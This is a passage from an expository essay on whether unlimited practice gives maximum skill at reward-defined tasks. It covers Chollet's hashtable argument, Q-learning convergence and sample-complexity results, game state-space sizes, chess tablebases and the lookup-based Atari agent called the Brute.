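# Whether unlimited practice in video games gives maximum skill at any task with a defined reward, and what that shows about generality

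## The claim and the terms it uses

A program that learns to play a video game gets better with practice, and a computer can run many copies of the game at once, faster than any person plays, for months. One question, which belongs to the theory of machine learning, is whether unlimited practice would bring such a program to the highest possible score, at games and at every other task whose outcomes a computer can score. A separate question is whether that score would be a sign of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) said unequivocally that it would not.

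Chollet was then a software engineer at Google and the creator of Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks. The most publicised work in the field at the time was matches against top human players, with DeepMind's programs playing Go and StarCraft and OpenAI's playing Dota 2. Chollet saw a precedent in chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell had noted that people use planning, evaluation, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess, and researchers then assumed that a chess machine would need them all too. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its builders learned how to make a machine play chess but little about human thought. Chollet thought the video-game systems were repeating this pattern, using data in place of Deep Blue's hand-written knowledge.

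Chollet's central illustration is a hashtable, a data structure that keeps each item at an address computed from the item itself. His version uses a *locality-sensitive* hash, a function that tends to give similar inputs the same address. He writes that such a system has only "trace amounts of generalization power" but can "solve" (the quotation marks are his) every task that can supply unlimited examples, "such as any video game". This only requires collecting a dense sampling of the situations and storing an appropriate action with each. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he makes the same point with nearest-neighbor search. Given near-infinite data, even this crude method plays video games with superhuman skill, but it loses that skill if the rules change slightly.

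### A table that plays a game

In a small example game, a ball drops straight down a screen 100 columns wide, one row per step. At each step, the player can move a paddle along the bottom one column left or right, or leave it in place. A catch earns 1 point and a miss earns 0. Apart from the player's move, what happens next depends only on the ball's column, its height above the paddle and the paddle's column. Each combination of these three numbers is a *situation* (learning theorists say *state*). Each number has 100 possible values, so there are 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, situations.

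Left, right and stay are the *actions*. The *reward* is the number that a task returns after an action, here the point for a catch. A task has a *defined reward* if this number can be computed for every outcome. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Move towards the ball's column and stay once you are under it" is a policy, and no other policy scores higher in this game. *Experience* is the situations, actions and rewards from a learner's training, and *skill* is the score the learner reaches on the task.

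A lookup table is a policy written out as a list of situations, each with one action. If every row holds the right action, the table plays perfectly in those situations, but a plain table has nothing to return for any other. The Python dict is an exact-match table of this kind, so it is Chollet's textbook example of a system without any generalization.

The locality-sensitive hash partly fixes this. Suppose it divides each of the three numbers by ten and drops the remainder. During training, the table stored the action "left" for ball column 42, ball height 76 and paddle column 55, which have the address (4, 7, 5). Later, the ball is at column 44 and height 73, and the paddle is at column 58. The table has no entry for these exact positions, but they have the same address, so it returns "left", which is the correct move.

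The same hash can also lead to a lost point. An entry for ball column 42, height 6 and paddle column 41 stores the action "right" at address (4, 0, 4). If the ball is at column 41 and height 5 and the paddle is at column 46, the address is the same, so the table returns "right", although the paddle had exactly enough steps to move the five columns left to the ball. More practice does not fix this, because all the situations at one address share one action. This is what Chollet means when he says that the hash function alone determines how far such a system generalizes, whatever the amount of data.

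Chollet gives nearest neighbor as his example of a locality-sensitive hash, which is a little loose because a nearest-neighbor rule has no fixed boxes. It looks for the stored situation closest to the new one, so more data does help. The closest entry keeps getting closer, and once all million situations are stored, it is the new situation itself. The argument works for nearest neighbor, or for boxes so fine that no box holds two situations that call for different moves. *Dense sampling* then means that every situation that matters is close to one in the training data.

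He also assumes in this paragraph that the appropriate action is known. In the ball game, the point can come dozens of steps after the move that won or lost it, so a learner has to work backwards from the point to the move. Learning theory has theorems showing that this kind of learning converges, but they have their own conditions. It is also unclear what the rows of the table should be. In Chollet's formal definitions, a single screen frame of the strategy game Warcraft III counts as a situation, and the program that plays may keep a working memory for whatever the frame does not show. A table with only single frames as rows, and no memory, would give the same move for two moments that look alike but need different moves.

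### Degrees of generalization

Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. He sorts systems by how much of it they have. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible board has none, since nothing about the game is uncertain. *Local generalization* is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution (a range of cases and their frequencies), given a dense enough sample of it. An image classifier generalizes locally when it trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts pictures it has not seen. *Broad generalization* covers a whole domain of activity, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself under all conditions and a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.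 *Extreme generalization* extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019 he knew of no example outside biology. He calls extreme generalization *generality* when the tasks fall within human experience, and the word has this meaning in the argument.

Oddly, the hashtable in the ball game drops on this scale as its score rises. While it still has gaps, it generalizes locally. Once it holds the right action for all million situations, no new situations remain, and it belongs with the tic-tac-toe program at the bottom of the scale.

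Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalization by whose past experience counts. *System-centric generalization* means handling situations that the system has not encountered. For example, a program might train on some levels of CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, and then play new ones. *Developer-aware generalization* means handling situations that the developers have not encountered either. New CoinRun levels do not meet this condition, because the developers have the level generator and can produce as many training levels as they like. The GVGAI competition is designed to measure developer-aware generalization by testing programs on a set of unseen games.

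The difference between system-centric and developer-aware measures matters even for the ball game. The person who wrote the hash chose to divide the numbers by ten, knowing that nearby columns usually need the same move. A system-centric measure credits the table with the correct "left" at column 44, while a developer-aware measure accounts for the knowledge that person supplied.

### The argument in six steps

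Chollet does not number his premises. In order, they run as follows.

1. A game supplies unlimited experience, because a computer can run it as often as anyone wants.
2. Unlimited experience covers the situations of the game densely.
3. A table that covers the situations densely plays as well as possible.
4. Such a table hardly generalizes.
5. So high skill at a game is no evidence of intelligence.
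6. So building systems with high skill at games brings generality no nearer.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about learning, and each could fail on technical grounds. Step 2 is the claim that playing a great deal is enough to obtain a dense sampling. Chollet describes a dense sampling as something one has to obtain, which leaves open whether play is enough. Step 3 is also stronger than most of his wording. He writes of "beyond-human level performance", but the best human score in a game may be well below the highest possible score.

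Step 4 is nearly true by construction, since Chollet picked the hashtable for its lack of generalization. How much it matters depends on how closely real systems resemble the table. In 2019 he held that the evidence pointed to a close resemblance. He described deep-learning models as local-generalization systems, "conceptually similar" to a locality-sensitive hashtable, and his usual example of their brittleness was OpenAI's Dota 2 player. This was an empirical claim, and he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly, but wrote that showing this would require measuring their generalization, not just beating human champions again. His position has since moved. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper on which Chollet is the benchmark designer, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) credits reasoning models (language models that work through a long chain of intermediate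 text before they answer) with "non-zero fluid intelligence", the capacity to adapt to a task one has not prepared for. This does not affect the hashtable example, since the table was never meant to be a good learner.

Step 5 rests on a single case, because if a system with almost no generalization can reach a top score, then a top score does not prove generalization. Inferring intelligence from skill is usually safe with people because, as Chollet explains, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it and could have applied the same abilities to something else. A machine, however, may have been designed for chess from the start. Chollet allows one exception, a test of acquiring new skills across a broad range of previously unknown tasks. This fits his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience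 into skill.

Step 6 moves from programs to research. Chollet thinks that the people who filled the table did not find a method with wider uses, which is a separate claim from saying that the finished table is unintelligent. In an email interview for The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI intelligence* (2019), he said that he could surely get a deep-learning system to superhuman play at Warcraft III with enough engineers and computing power, at a cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars. He added that doing so would teach him nothing about intelligence, and at best something about how to scale up deep learning.

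### A modest reading and a strong one

Chollet's writings support claims of very different strength. The modest claim is that developers can "buy" skill with data. More training on a task raises the score on that task without making the system any better at dealing with novelty, so the score means little unless one knows how much practice and built-in knowledge produced it. Developers can also buy skill with built-in knowledge, as they did with Deep Blue. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run tests of artificial general intelligence, repeats the modest claim on its website. This claim does not need step 3, because it requires only that the score rises with data while generalization stays the same.

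On the strong reading, a learner with enough data attains maximum skill at any task with a defined reward. Chollet came close to this claim in his interview with The Verge, where he said that one "can achieve arbitrary skills at arbitrary tasks" by sampling infinite data about the task or by spending infinite engineering resources.

His condition, though, is infinite data, and a task can have a defined reward without providing infinite data. His own textbook gives the example of a neural network that has to learn the launch parameters for landing a rocket on the moon. Whether the rocket landed is a clear reward, but the network would need tens of thousands or even millions of launches, and every launch uses up a rocket. A video game avoids this problem because the game is its own simulator. Outside games, the strong reading holds only if there is also a faithful simulator or some other practical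 way to run enough trials.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim. It states that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a task domain, without new science, if the underlying model's training text contains enough knowledge of the domain and the task returns verifiable feedback. A defined reward roughly supplies the feedback but not the knowledge. Reliable automation also falls well short of maximum skill.

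Even where data can in principle be generated, it may be impractical to generate enough. In the original paper, Chollet called dense sampling impractical for valuable real-world applications such as fully autonomous driving, and cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep-learning model to learn to drive by plain supervised training. He explained in the interview that the amount of data needed grows combinatorially with the complexity of the task. In the ball game, a second ball adds two more numbers to each situation, a column and a height, which raises the number of situations from a million to 100⁵, or ten billion. A third ball makes it 100⁷, or a hundred trillion, and a simulator running a thousand steps a second would need about three thousand years to visit each situation once. A person who could play with one ball would understand the new game at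 a glance. The strong reading avoids this problem only because it assumes unlimited data, an assumption the modest reading doesn't need, since ordinary amounts of data already produce some skill.

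## When unlimited samples guarantee the best possible play

According to step 3 of the argument, a table that covers the situations densely gives the best possible play. This is obvious if every row already contains the right action, but a learner that starts with an empty table has to find those actions from experience. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, has exact results on when such a learner ends up with the right table and how much experience it needs.

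### Working backwards from the reward

The theory treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts: a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation given the present situation and action, a reward for each situation and action, and a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present situation and action. The ball game fits this description, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1 because each move leads to exactly one next situation.

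The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The learner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a point ten steps away counts as about 0.35. The *value* of a situation under a policy is the average total discounted reward that the policy collects from there on. The *optimal value function*, V∗, gives the highest value that any policy can reach from each situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least one policy reaches the highest value from every situation at once. A learner therefore never has to give up value in one situation to gain it in another, so "the best possible play" has a definite meaning.

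V∗ alone does not tell a player what to do. For that the learner needs Q∗(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max_b Q∗(s′, b)

Here r(s, a) is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next situation, and the sum runs over all situations s′. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible next situations. A player with a table of Q∗ takes the action with the largest number in the row for the current situation. For the ball game, the table has three million numbers, one for each of three actions in each of a million situations.

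Christopher Watkins introduced *Q-learning*, a way to estimate this table from experience, in his doctoral thesis of 1989. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the learner changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)]

The *step size* α (alpha) determines how far the entry moves from its old number towards the new evidence in the square brackets.

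In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every entry in the table starts at zero. The ball is falling in column 42. In situation Y, the ball is two rows above the paddle, which is in column 44. Moving left leads to situation X, where the ball is one row above the paddle and the paddle is in column 43. Moving left again catches the ball. The learner happens to move left both times in three games in a row.

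- In the first game, the move from Y returns no reward and leads to a row of zeros, so its entry stays at 0. The move from X earns the point and ends the game, so its entry becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- In the second game, the entry for Y becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and the entry for X becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.
- In the third game, the entry for Y becomes 0.5 × 0.225 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.45.

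With more games, the two entries approach their true values, 1 and 0.9. The entries for "stay" and "right" in these rows remain at 0 because either move makes the learner miss, so a learner that follows the finished table moves left in both situations. Credit for the catch moves back one step per game, so if the ball starts 99 rows up, the learner needs at least 99 games before the entry for an opening move rises above 0.

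### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that these updates converge to Q∗ with probability 1, for every action in every situation, under the following conditions.

- The task has finitely many situations and finitely many actions.
- The situation contains everything that matters: the probabilities of the next situation, and the average reward, depend only on the present situation and action.
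- These probabilities and averages stay the same throughout training.
- No reward exceeds some fixed limit in size.
- For each situation-action pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies.
- The learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- The learner keeps a separate entry for each pair. Watkins had shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other ways of representing the values.
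- The discount factor is below 1.

The step sizes must shrink slowly enough for the learner to correct a bad starting guess, but fast enough that single lucky or unlucky outcomes stop shifting the entries much. A constant step size of 0.5 violates this condition, and it works in the ball game only because the game has no element of chance.

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card (the situation, the action, the reward, the next situation and the step size) and stacking the cards in order. They then define an artificial game played with the stack. To take an action in a situation, the player searches down from the top for a card with that situation and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next situation written there, and continues with only the cards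 below. On tails, the player keeps searching down the stack. Watkins and Dayan show that after n experiences the entries of the Q table are exactly the optimal values of this artificial game. As the stack grows, the game's transition frequencies and average rewards approach those of the real game, so the entries of the Q table approach the real game's optimal values.

The theorem does not require the experiences to form a continuous game. An experience can begin in a different situation from the one where the last ended, so a learner may restart the game from any situation.

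A learner that converges perfectly maximizes the discounted total, so it can end up with a lower score than was possible. With γ = 0.9, two points that arrive seven steps from now count as 0.96, so the learner will take one point now instead. This does no harm in the ball game, because the player cannot make the catch happen sooner. Watkins and Dayan also sketch a version with γ = 1, which maximizes the plain score, for games that are certain to end whatever the player does.

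Two of the other conditions exclude many games. The second would fail if the ball in the example could drift left or right and the table recorded only its position, because the same row would then cover a ball drifting towards the paddle and a ball drifting away from it. The third fails if an opponent is learning at the same time. A fixed opponent is acceptable, since its habits can be included in the game's probabilities, but the table then converges to the best play against that opponent, which may be poor play against another.

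Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every pair infinitely often may look like a strong condition, but reply that in a game of chance no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The learner does not need infinite experience to play perfectly, however. A finite task has a smallest gap between the value of a best action and the value of an inferior one. Once every entry is within half that gap of its true value, which happens after finitely many steps, the largest entry in each row belongs to a best action. But nobody knows the size of the gap beforehand, so nobody can tell from the theorem when the learner has reached that point.

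### How many samples the guarantee costs

Chen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the early theory. It let the number of samples go to infinity while keeping everything else fixed, so it offered little guidance for tasks with very many situations. Later work supplies numbers. The most favourable case for step 3 is a learner with a *resettable simulator*, which the literature calls a generative model. The learner can choose any situation and action and sample what happens next any number of times. It never has to reach a situation by playing, which is a separate difficulty for learners that cannot reset the game.

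For this case Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows as

S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. ε (epsilon) is the largest error that anyone will accept in any entry of the Q table, with rewards between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count: 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The logarithm also involves the accepted probability that the whole procedure fails.

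A simple method achieves this rate. The learner draws the same number of samples for every situation-action pair, records how often each next situation followed, and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. It then solves the estimated game by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly.

For a small task with S = 1,000, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4,000 / (0.001 × 0.01), or 4 × 10⁸ samples, which is 100,000 for every situation-action pair. No value in this task can exceed 10, so an error of 0.1 is one per cent of the range. The count is only approximate because the formula leaves out a constant and a logarithm. The theorem by Azar and colleagues includes both, with a constant of 68, and guarantees success with 95 per cent confidence after nearly 4 × 10¹¹ samples. The constant in their lower bound is 1/8,100. The formula is more reliable for showing how the number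 of samples scales. Doubling the number of situations doubles it, halving the error quadruples it, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same ε multiplies it by a thousand.

No algorithm can improve on this rate for all games. Azar and colleagues proved this with a family of games in which each action in each starting situation leads to its own room. The room gives one point per step, and after each step the player either stays, with probability p, or moves permanently to a place that gives no points. The action's value is therefore γ / (1 − γp). In the proof, p is one of two nearly equal numbers, which are about 0.963 and 0.967 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The corresponding values are 6.75 and 6.96. These are more than 2ε apart, so no single estimate can be within ε of both, and the learner has to find out which p applies.

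This is the problem of telling two slightly different biased coins apart, which can only be done by tossing the coin many times. The number of tosses needed grows as p(1 − p) divided by the square of the difference between the two probabilities. In these games, p(1 − p) is proportional to 1 − γ, and the squared difference is proportional to (1 − γ)⁴ε², so the number of tosses for a single room grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). The rooms are independent, so tosses in one don't help the learner judge another. The learner must therefore repeat the tosses for every state-action pair, which multiplies the total by SA.

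That last step shows that to get below the bound, a learner must know, or correctly guess, that some situations resemble others. In the ball game, the best move depends only on the ball's height and on how far the paddle is to the left or right of the ball. A table that uses this fact needs 199 × 100 rows instead of a million. Knowing that a game involves no chance also helps, because a single try then reveals everything about a situation-action pair. Three million samples are then enough to cover the whole ball game, and a simulator running a thousand steps a second produces them in 50 minutes. In both cases, the learner needs fewer samples because it has knowledge about the game that it did not get from sampling.

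Play can be less accurate than the table of values behind it. A player who always picks the largest of several slightly wrong values can lose more than the error in any one of them, in the worst case by a factor on the order of the effective horizon. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) showed that the count-and-solve method avoids this extra loss, so the same rate of samples suffices to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every situation. The result required ε to be no larger than the square root of the effective horizon, and Chen and colleagues report a version that covers every meaningful ε. Some of these sample sizes are too small to estimate the game's probabilities with any accuracy. A learner can therefore play a game nearly perfectly with only a rough record of how it works, which is consistent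 with Chollet's view that a high score requires little understanding.

Plain Q-learning, the method in the worked example, needs more samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that with two or more actions the number of samples it needs grows as SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and they constructed a task with only four situations and two actions on which the fourth power is unavoidable. For the small task above, the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is ten. Q-learning needs these extra samples because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The larger of the two estimates is 6 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 5.5, and the update passes this overestimate back to earlier situations.

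The choice of step sizes can increase the amount of practice needed by far more than that. Li and colleagues list an earlier guarantee, by Even-Dar and Mansour, for steps that shrink as 1/t, which satisfy the convergence theorem. Its bound on the number of samples includes a factor of 2 to the power of the effective horizon, which is about a thousand for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. A learner can therefore meet every condition for eventually reaching the best possible play and still have no useful guarantee for any feasible amount of practice.

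### What the similarity rule changes

These results all assume a table with one entry per situation-action pair. The guarantee doesn't hold for the fixed boxes of Chollet's locality-sensitive hash, because two situations that need different moves can share a box, as at address (4, 0, 4) in the ball game. If two such situations come up equally often, and only the correct move earns the point in each, any rule that treats them alike can collect at most half the points on average. The theorem doesn't apply to these boxes because what happens next depends on facts that the address leaves out.

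The remedy is to use smaller boxes. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, worked out how small they must be when a situation consists of d continuous numbers. Their learner first places centre points so that every situation lies within a distance h of at least one centre. It keeps a value for each action at each centre. Each experience counts towards all centres within h of it, and the value of a new situation is a weighted average over the nearby centres. Once the learner has tried every action near every centre, it updates all the values together and begins another round.

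Shah and Xie have to assume that rewards and probabilities change only gradually between nearby situations. The optimal values then also change gradually, by at most some constant C times the distance between situations. A net of width h = ε(1 − γ)/(4C) guarantees an error of at most ε. For any fixed width, the guarantee therefore allows some error that only a finer net can reduce.

The number of centres needed to cover a d-dimensional space to within h grows as (1/h)ᵈ. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a very gentle game in which C = 1, h is 1/400 of the range of each number. One number then needs about 400 centres, three numbers need about 64 million, and six need about 4 × 10¹⁵. Bellman called this kind of growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

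The number of samples needed grows in the same way. If random moves quickly lead everywhere in the space, Shah and Xie's method needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε to the power d + 3, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for every algorithm there is some smooth task that requires at least the power d + 2. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) closed the gap with two methods that reach d + 2 by making better use of the samples. One of them keeps every sample, so it is closer to Chollet's picture of a store of remembered situations. Nearest-neighbour learning can therefore converge to the best possible play at a rate that no method can improve on in general, but that rate is very slow. Halving the error takes 32 times as many samples in three dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in ten.

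Even the smoothness assumption fits games poorly. In the ball game, with one step left, a paddle one column from the ball can still win, but a paddle two columns away has lost. If the 100 columns span a range of 1, the optimal value changes by a whole point over a distance of 0.01, so C is at least 100. The formula then gives a cell width of 1/40,000, far narrower than a column. Cells that small hold one situation each, so the similarity rule becomes an exact table again. Games have many such abrupt changes in value, depending on whether a piece is under attack or a jump clears a gap. A similarity rule helps only if it groups situations that call for the same move, and finding such a rule is a different task from collecting more data.

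### How large the tables would be

The formulas do not give a value for S, which is enormous for real games. The Atari 2600, the 1977 console whose games became a standard test for learning programs, has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, which can take 2¹⁰²⁴ settings (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸). Apart from a few hardware registers, the memory contains everything about the game that changes during play, so this is roughly an upper bound on the number of situations, though far more than play can reach. The ball game's three numbers would fit in three bytes, which could take nearly 17 million settings, but only a million occur because no number uses more than 100 of its byte's 256 settings. Real programs leave a much larger share of settings unused, since many bytes depend on each other or hardly change. The number of situations in a given Atari game therefore cannot be worked out from the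 size of the memory.

There is a good estimate of the number of legal chess positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Österlund (2025) started from a numbered list of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ candidate positions, known to include all the legal ones. He drew two million at random and found that 112,754 were legal. After a small correction for positions listed more than once, this gives about 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, or 5.5 per cent of the list. John Tromp, who worked with him, gave (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴ in *On the number of chess positions*, from an earlier sample of one million.

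Most of these positions would look bizarre to a chess player, with several extra queens or knights from promoted pawns. Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon, proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal positions if no pawn has been promoted. So the positions that matter in ordinary play may be millions of times fewer than the full count, but there are still far too many to list.

Each of the 32 playable squares in checkers is empty or holds one of four kinds of piece, so there are at most 5^32 arrangements of the board. Each of the 361 points on a full-size Go board is empty or holds a black or white stone, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements. Many of these arrangements could never arise in a game.

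| Game | Situations | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ball game | 10⁶ | exact |
| Checkers | below 2.4 × 10²² | 5³² arrangements of the board |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | estimate from random samples |
| Go (19 × 19) | below 1.8 × 10¹⁷² | 3³⁶¹ arrangements of the board |
| Atari 2600 | below 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ settings of the memory |

A billion machines, each visiting a billion positions a second, could visit every checkers position once in less than seven hours. A checkers table with one byte per position would fill 23 billion one-terabyte disks. The same machines would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years to visit every chess position once, which is around a billion times the age of the universe. Complete tables exist for chess endings with few pieces, because those endings have far fewer positions.

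A player using the finished table does not need every row. Its policy only has to be right in the situations that its own play leads to, and in the ball game there are at most a hundred of these per game. This is why Chollet speaks of the situations that matter. But without prior knowledge, a learner has no way to identify in advance which rows it can leave blank. It has to learn enough about the moves it will later avoid to determine that they are worse.

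### Which version is a theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved a version of step 3. In a finite task with fixed rules, where each situation includes everything that affects what happens next, a learner that keeps a separate entry for each situation-action pair and gets unlimited samples of every pair ends up with the best possible policy. This establishes the strong reading of Chollet's claim for tasks of that kind, but not for "any task with a defined reward". A defined reward helps meet only one of the theorem's conditions, that rewards be limited in size, and doesn't guarantee even that. The other conditions concern the situations, the rules and the sampling, and a task with a clear reward can fail all of them. The theorem also doesn't cover a fixed hash like the one Chollet mentions.

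For chess, Go or a typical Atari game, the strong reading is true only if data and storage are unlimited. It describes how a table that nobody can build would play. The theorems provide little evidence for or against the modest reading, that more practice raises the score without producing generality, because they concern the end of learning, and a learner's score may rise, stall or dip before then. Evidence for the modest reading has to come from systems that have actually played.

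Most of those systems have been neural networks, which do not keep a separate entry for each situation. The convergence theorem does not apply to them, and Shah and Xie remarked in 2018 that rigorous guarantees for Q-learning with deep networks were much less developed. A network that reaches a superhuman score at Go has visited only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so its success cannot be an example of step 3. Testing that step directly requires learners that look up their moves in a table with an entry for each situation.

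## Lookup learners that have played real games

A few programs choose their moves by looking them up. Tables for chess endings contain every position in those endings. The lookup programs that played Atari games from 2015 to 2017 could store only situations they had encountered in play. For any other situation, they either had no stored answer or guessed from similar entries.

### Chess endings

An *endgame table* lists every position with a given set of pieces on the board. For each position, it records whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss, and usually how many moves remain. A program with the right table looks up the position each legal move leads to and plays the move with the best result, so it never makes a mistake.

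In 1965, Richard Bellman proposed computing such tables backwards. The program lists all the positions, marks the checkmates, and then works back one move at a time. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and Black is to move. The black king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7. The program marks those two mates in its first pass. In the second, it marks the positions just before them as "White mates in one". In the third, it finds that both of Black's moves from c8 lead to marked positions, so it marks the original position as lost for Black. It stops when a pass finds nothing new, and the positions still unmarked are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program has to finish the tables for those endings first.

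Chess endings with five pieces, counting the kings, have about 26 billion positions, those with six have 3.8 trillion, and those with seven have 424 trillion. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free seven-piece table in 2018, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The table takes up 18.4 terabytes. A complete eight-piece table would need roughly a hundred times as much space, and nobody has made one.

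A partial eight-piece table exists, and according to Lichess' *Op1* it fills 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). It covers the positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only about 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but an estimated half of those that come up in real games. People who know chess can therefore save a lot of space by choosing which rows to fill.

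IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions a position in the partial table that takes 584 moves to win. The win is only theoretical, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The rule also means that two identical arrangements of pieces can have different results if forty of the fifty moves have already been played in one of them.

Endgame tables confirm that a complete table plays perfectly, which is the easy half of step 3. They provide no evidence about practice, because the program that builds them works from the rules and never plays a game. They also cover only a tiny fraction of chess, which has about 10³⁰ times as many legal positions as the seven-piece endings. A seven-piece table has no entries for positions with eight pieces.

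### The Brute

The Atari programs learned from play. Most researchers tested them in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games. Its original version had no randomness, so each game always started from the same situation, and the same sequence of joystick moves always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that was built to exploit this.

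For the Brute, a situation is the entire history of the current game, meaning every action and every screen so far. It keeps these histories in a tree, with the start of the game at the root and a new branch for each action and the screen that followed. Every game then goes through the same steps:

1. At each point in the tree, the Brute takes the action with the highest stored value. Once in a while it takes a random action instead.
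2. When play reaches a history that is not in the tree, the Brute adds it.
3. When the game ends, the Brute goes back along the path from the last action to the first. It sets the value of each action to the reward that followed plus the value of the best known action after that. Untried actions count as minus infinity.

One try per action is enough in a game without chance. Each stored value is the best total that the Brute has found a way to reach. It is a lower bound, because a better, untried path may exist.

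In the ball game, suppose the ball always starts in column 42 and the paddle in column 55. The Brute eventually makes a catch by chance. Every action on that path then has the value 1, and the Brute repeats those actions in every later game. If the ball starts in column 43 instead, the first screen is different and the tree is empty from there. The Brute has no similarity rule, so nothing learned on one branch helps on another, even when the two branches reach the same situation by different routes.

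The Brute rarely acts at random. The paper's list of settings gives the probability of a random action as 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to that point in the tree (the paper's description of the algorithm has 0.05). With natural logarithms, that is about 1 in 220 after one visit and 1 in 1,800 after ten thousand. The probability shrinks so slowly that, with unlimited practice, the Brute would eventually try every sequence of moves and find the best one. The strong reading therefore holds for the Brute in any deterministic game of limited length, but only in principle. A game in these experiments could last five minutes, which is 3,600 decisions with 18 possible actions each. That allows about 10⁴⁵¹⁹ sequences, too many to try in practice.

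Machado and colleagues gave the Brute a realistic amount of practice on each of five games: 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play. They compared it with two learners that do generalize. DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015, uses a neural network to estimate Q values from the screen. The other, a version of an older method called Sarsa, adds up weighted features that people designed, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs.

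The Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix against DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 on Space Invaders against DQN's 673. It lost to both learners on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Freeway. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The Brute averaged about 1 point to DQN's 32, probably because the player scores only after a full crossing, which random moves seldom complete. In an earlier comparison from 2015, which measured scores differently, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

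These results are old, and the Brute was compared with learners that were weak by later standards. Nothing suggests that its scores were close to the highest possible. The results still support step 5 better than the imaginary hashtable does, because the Brute is a real program. It cannot generalize at all, yet it outscored the leading learners of the time on most of a standard set of games, so scores at that level could not have been evidence of generalization.

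### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues used *sticky actions* to test whether a policy responds to the screen or follows a memorized path. At every frame, the game has a 25 per cent chance of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. Most of these delays last a single frame, a sixtieth of a second, and a player who watches the screen can correct for them.

The Brute can't reliably follow its best stored path when its actions may be delayed. Suppose the path changes action twenty times, each change has a 25% chance of being delayed, and every delay leads to a slightly different screen. The chance of finishing the path without a delay is 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315. In all the other games, play leaves the stored path and continues on a branch where the Brute has little or no data.

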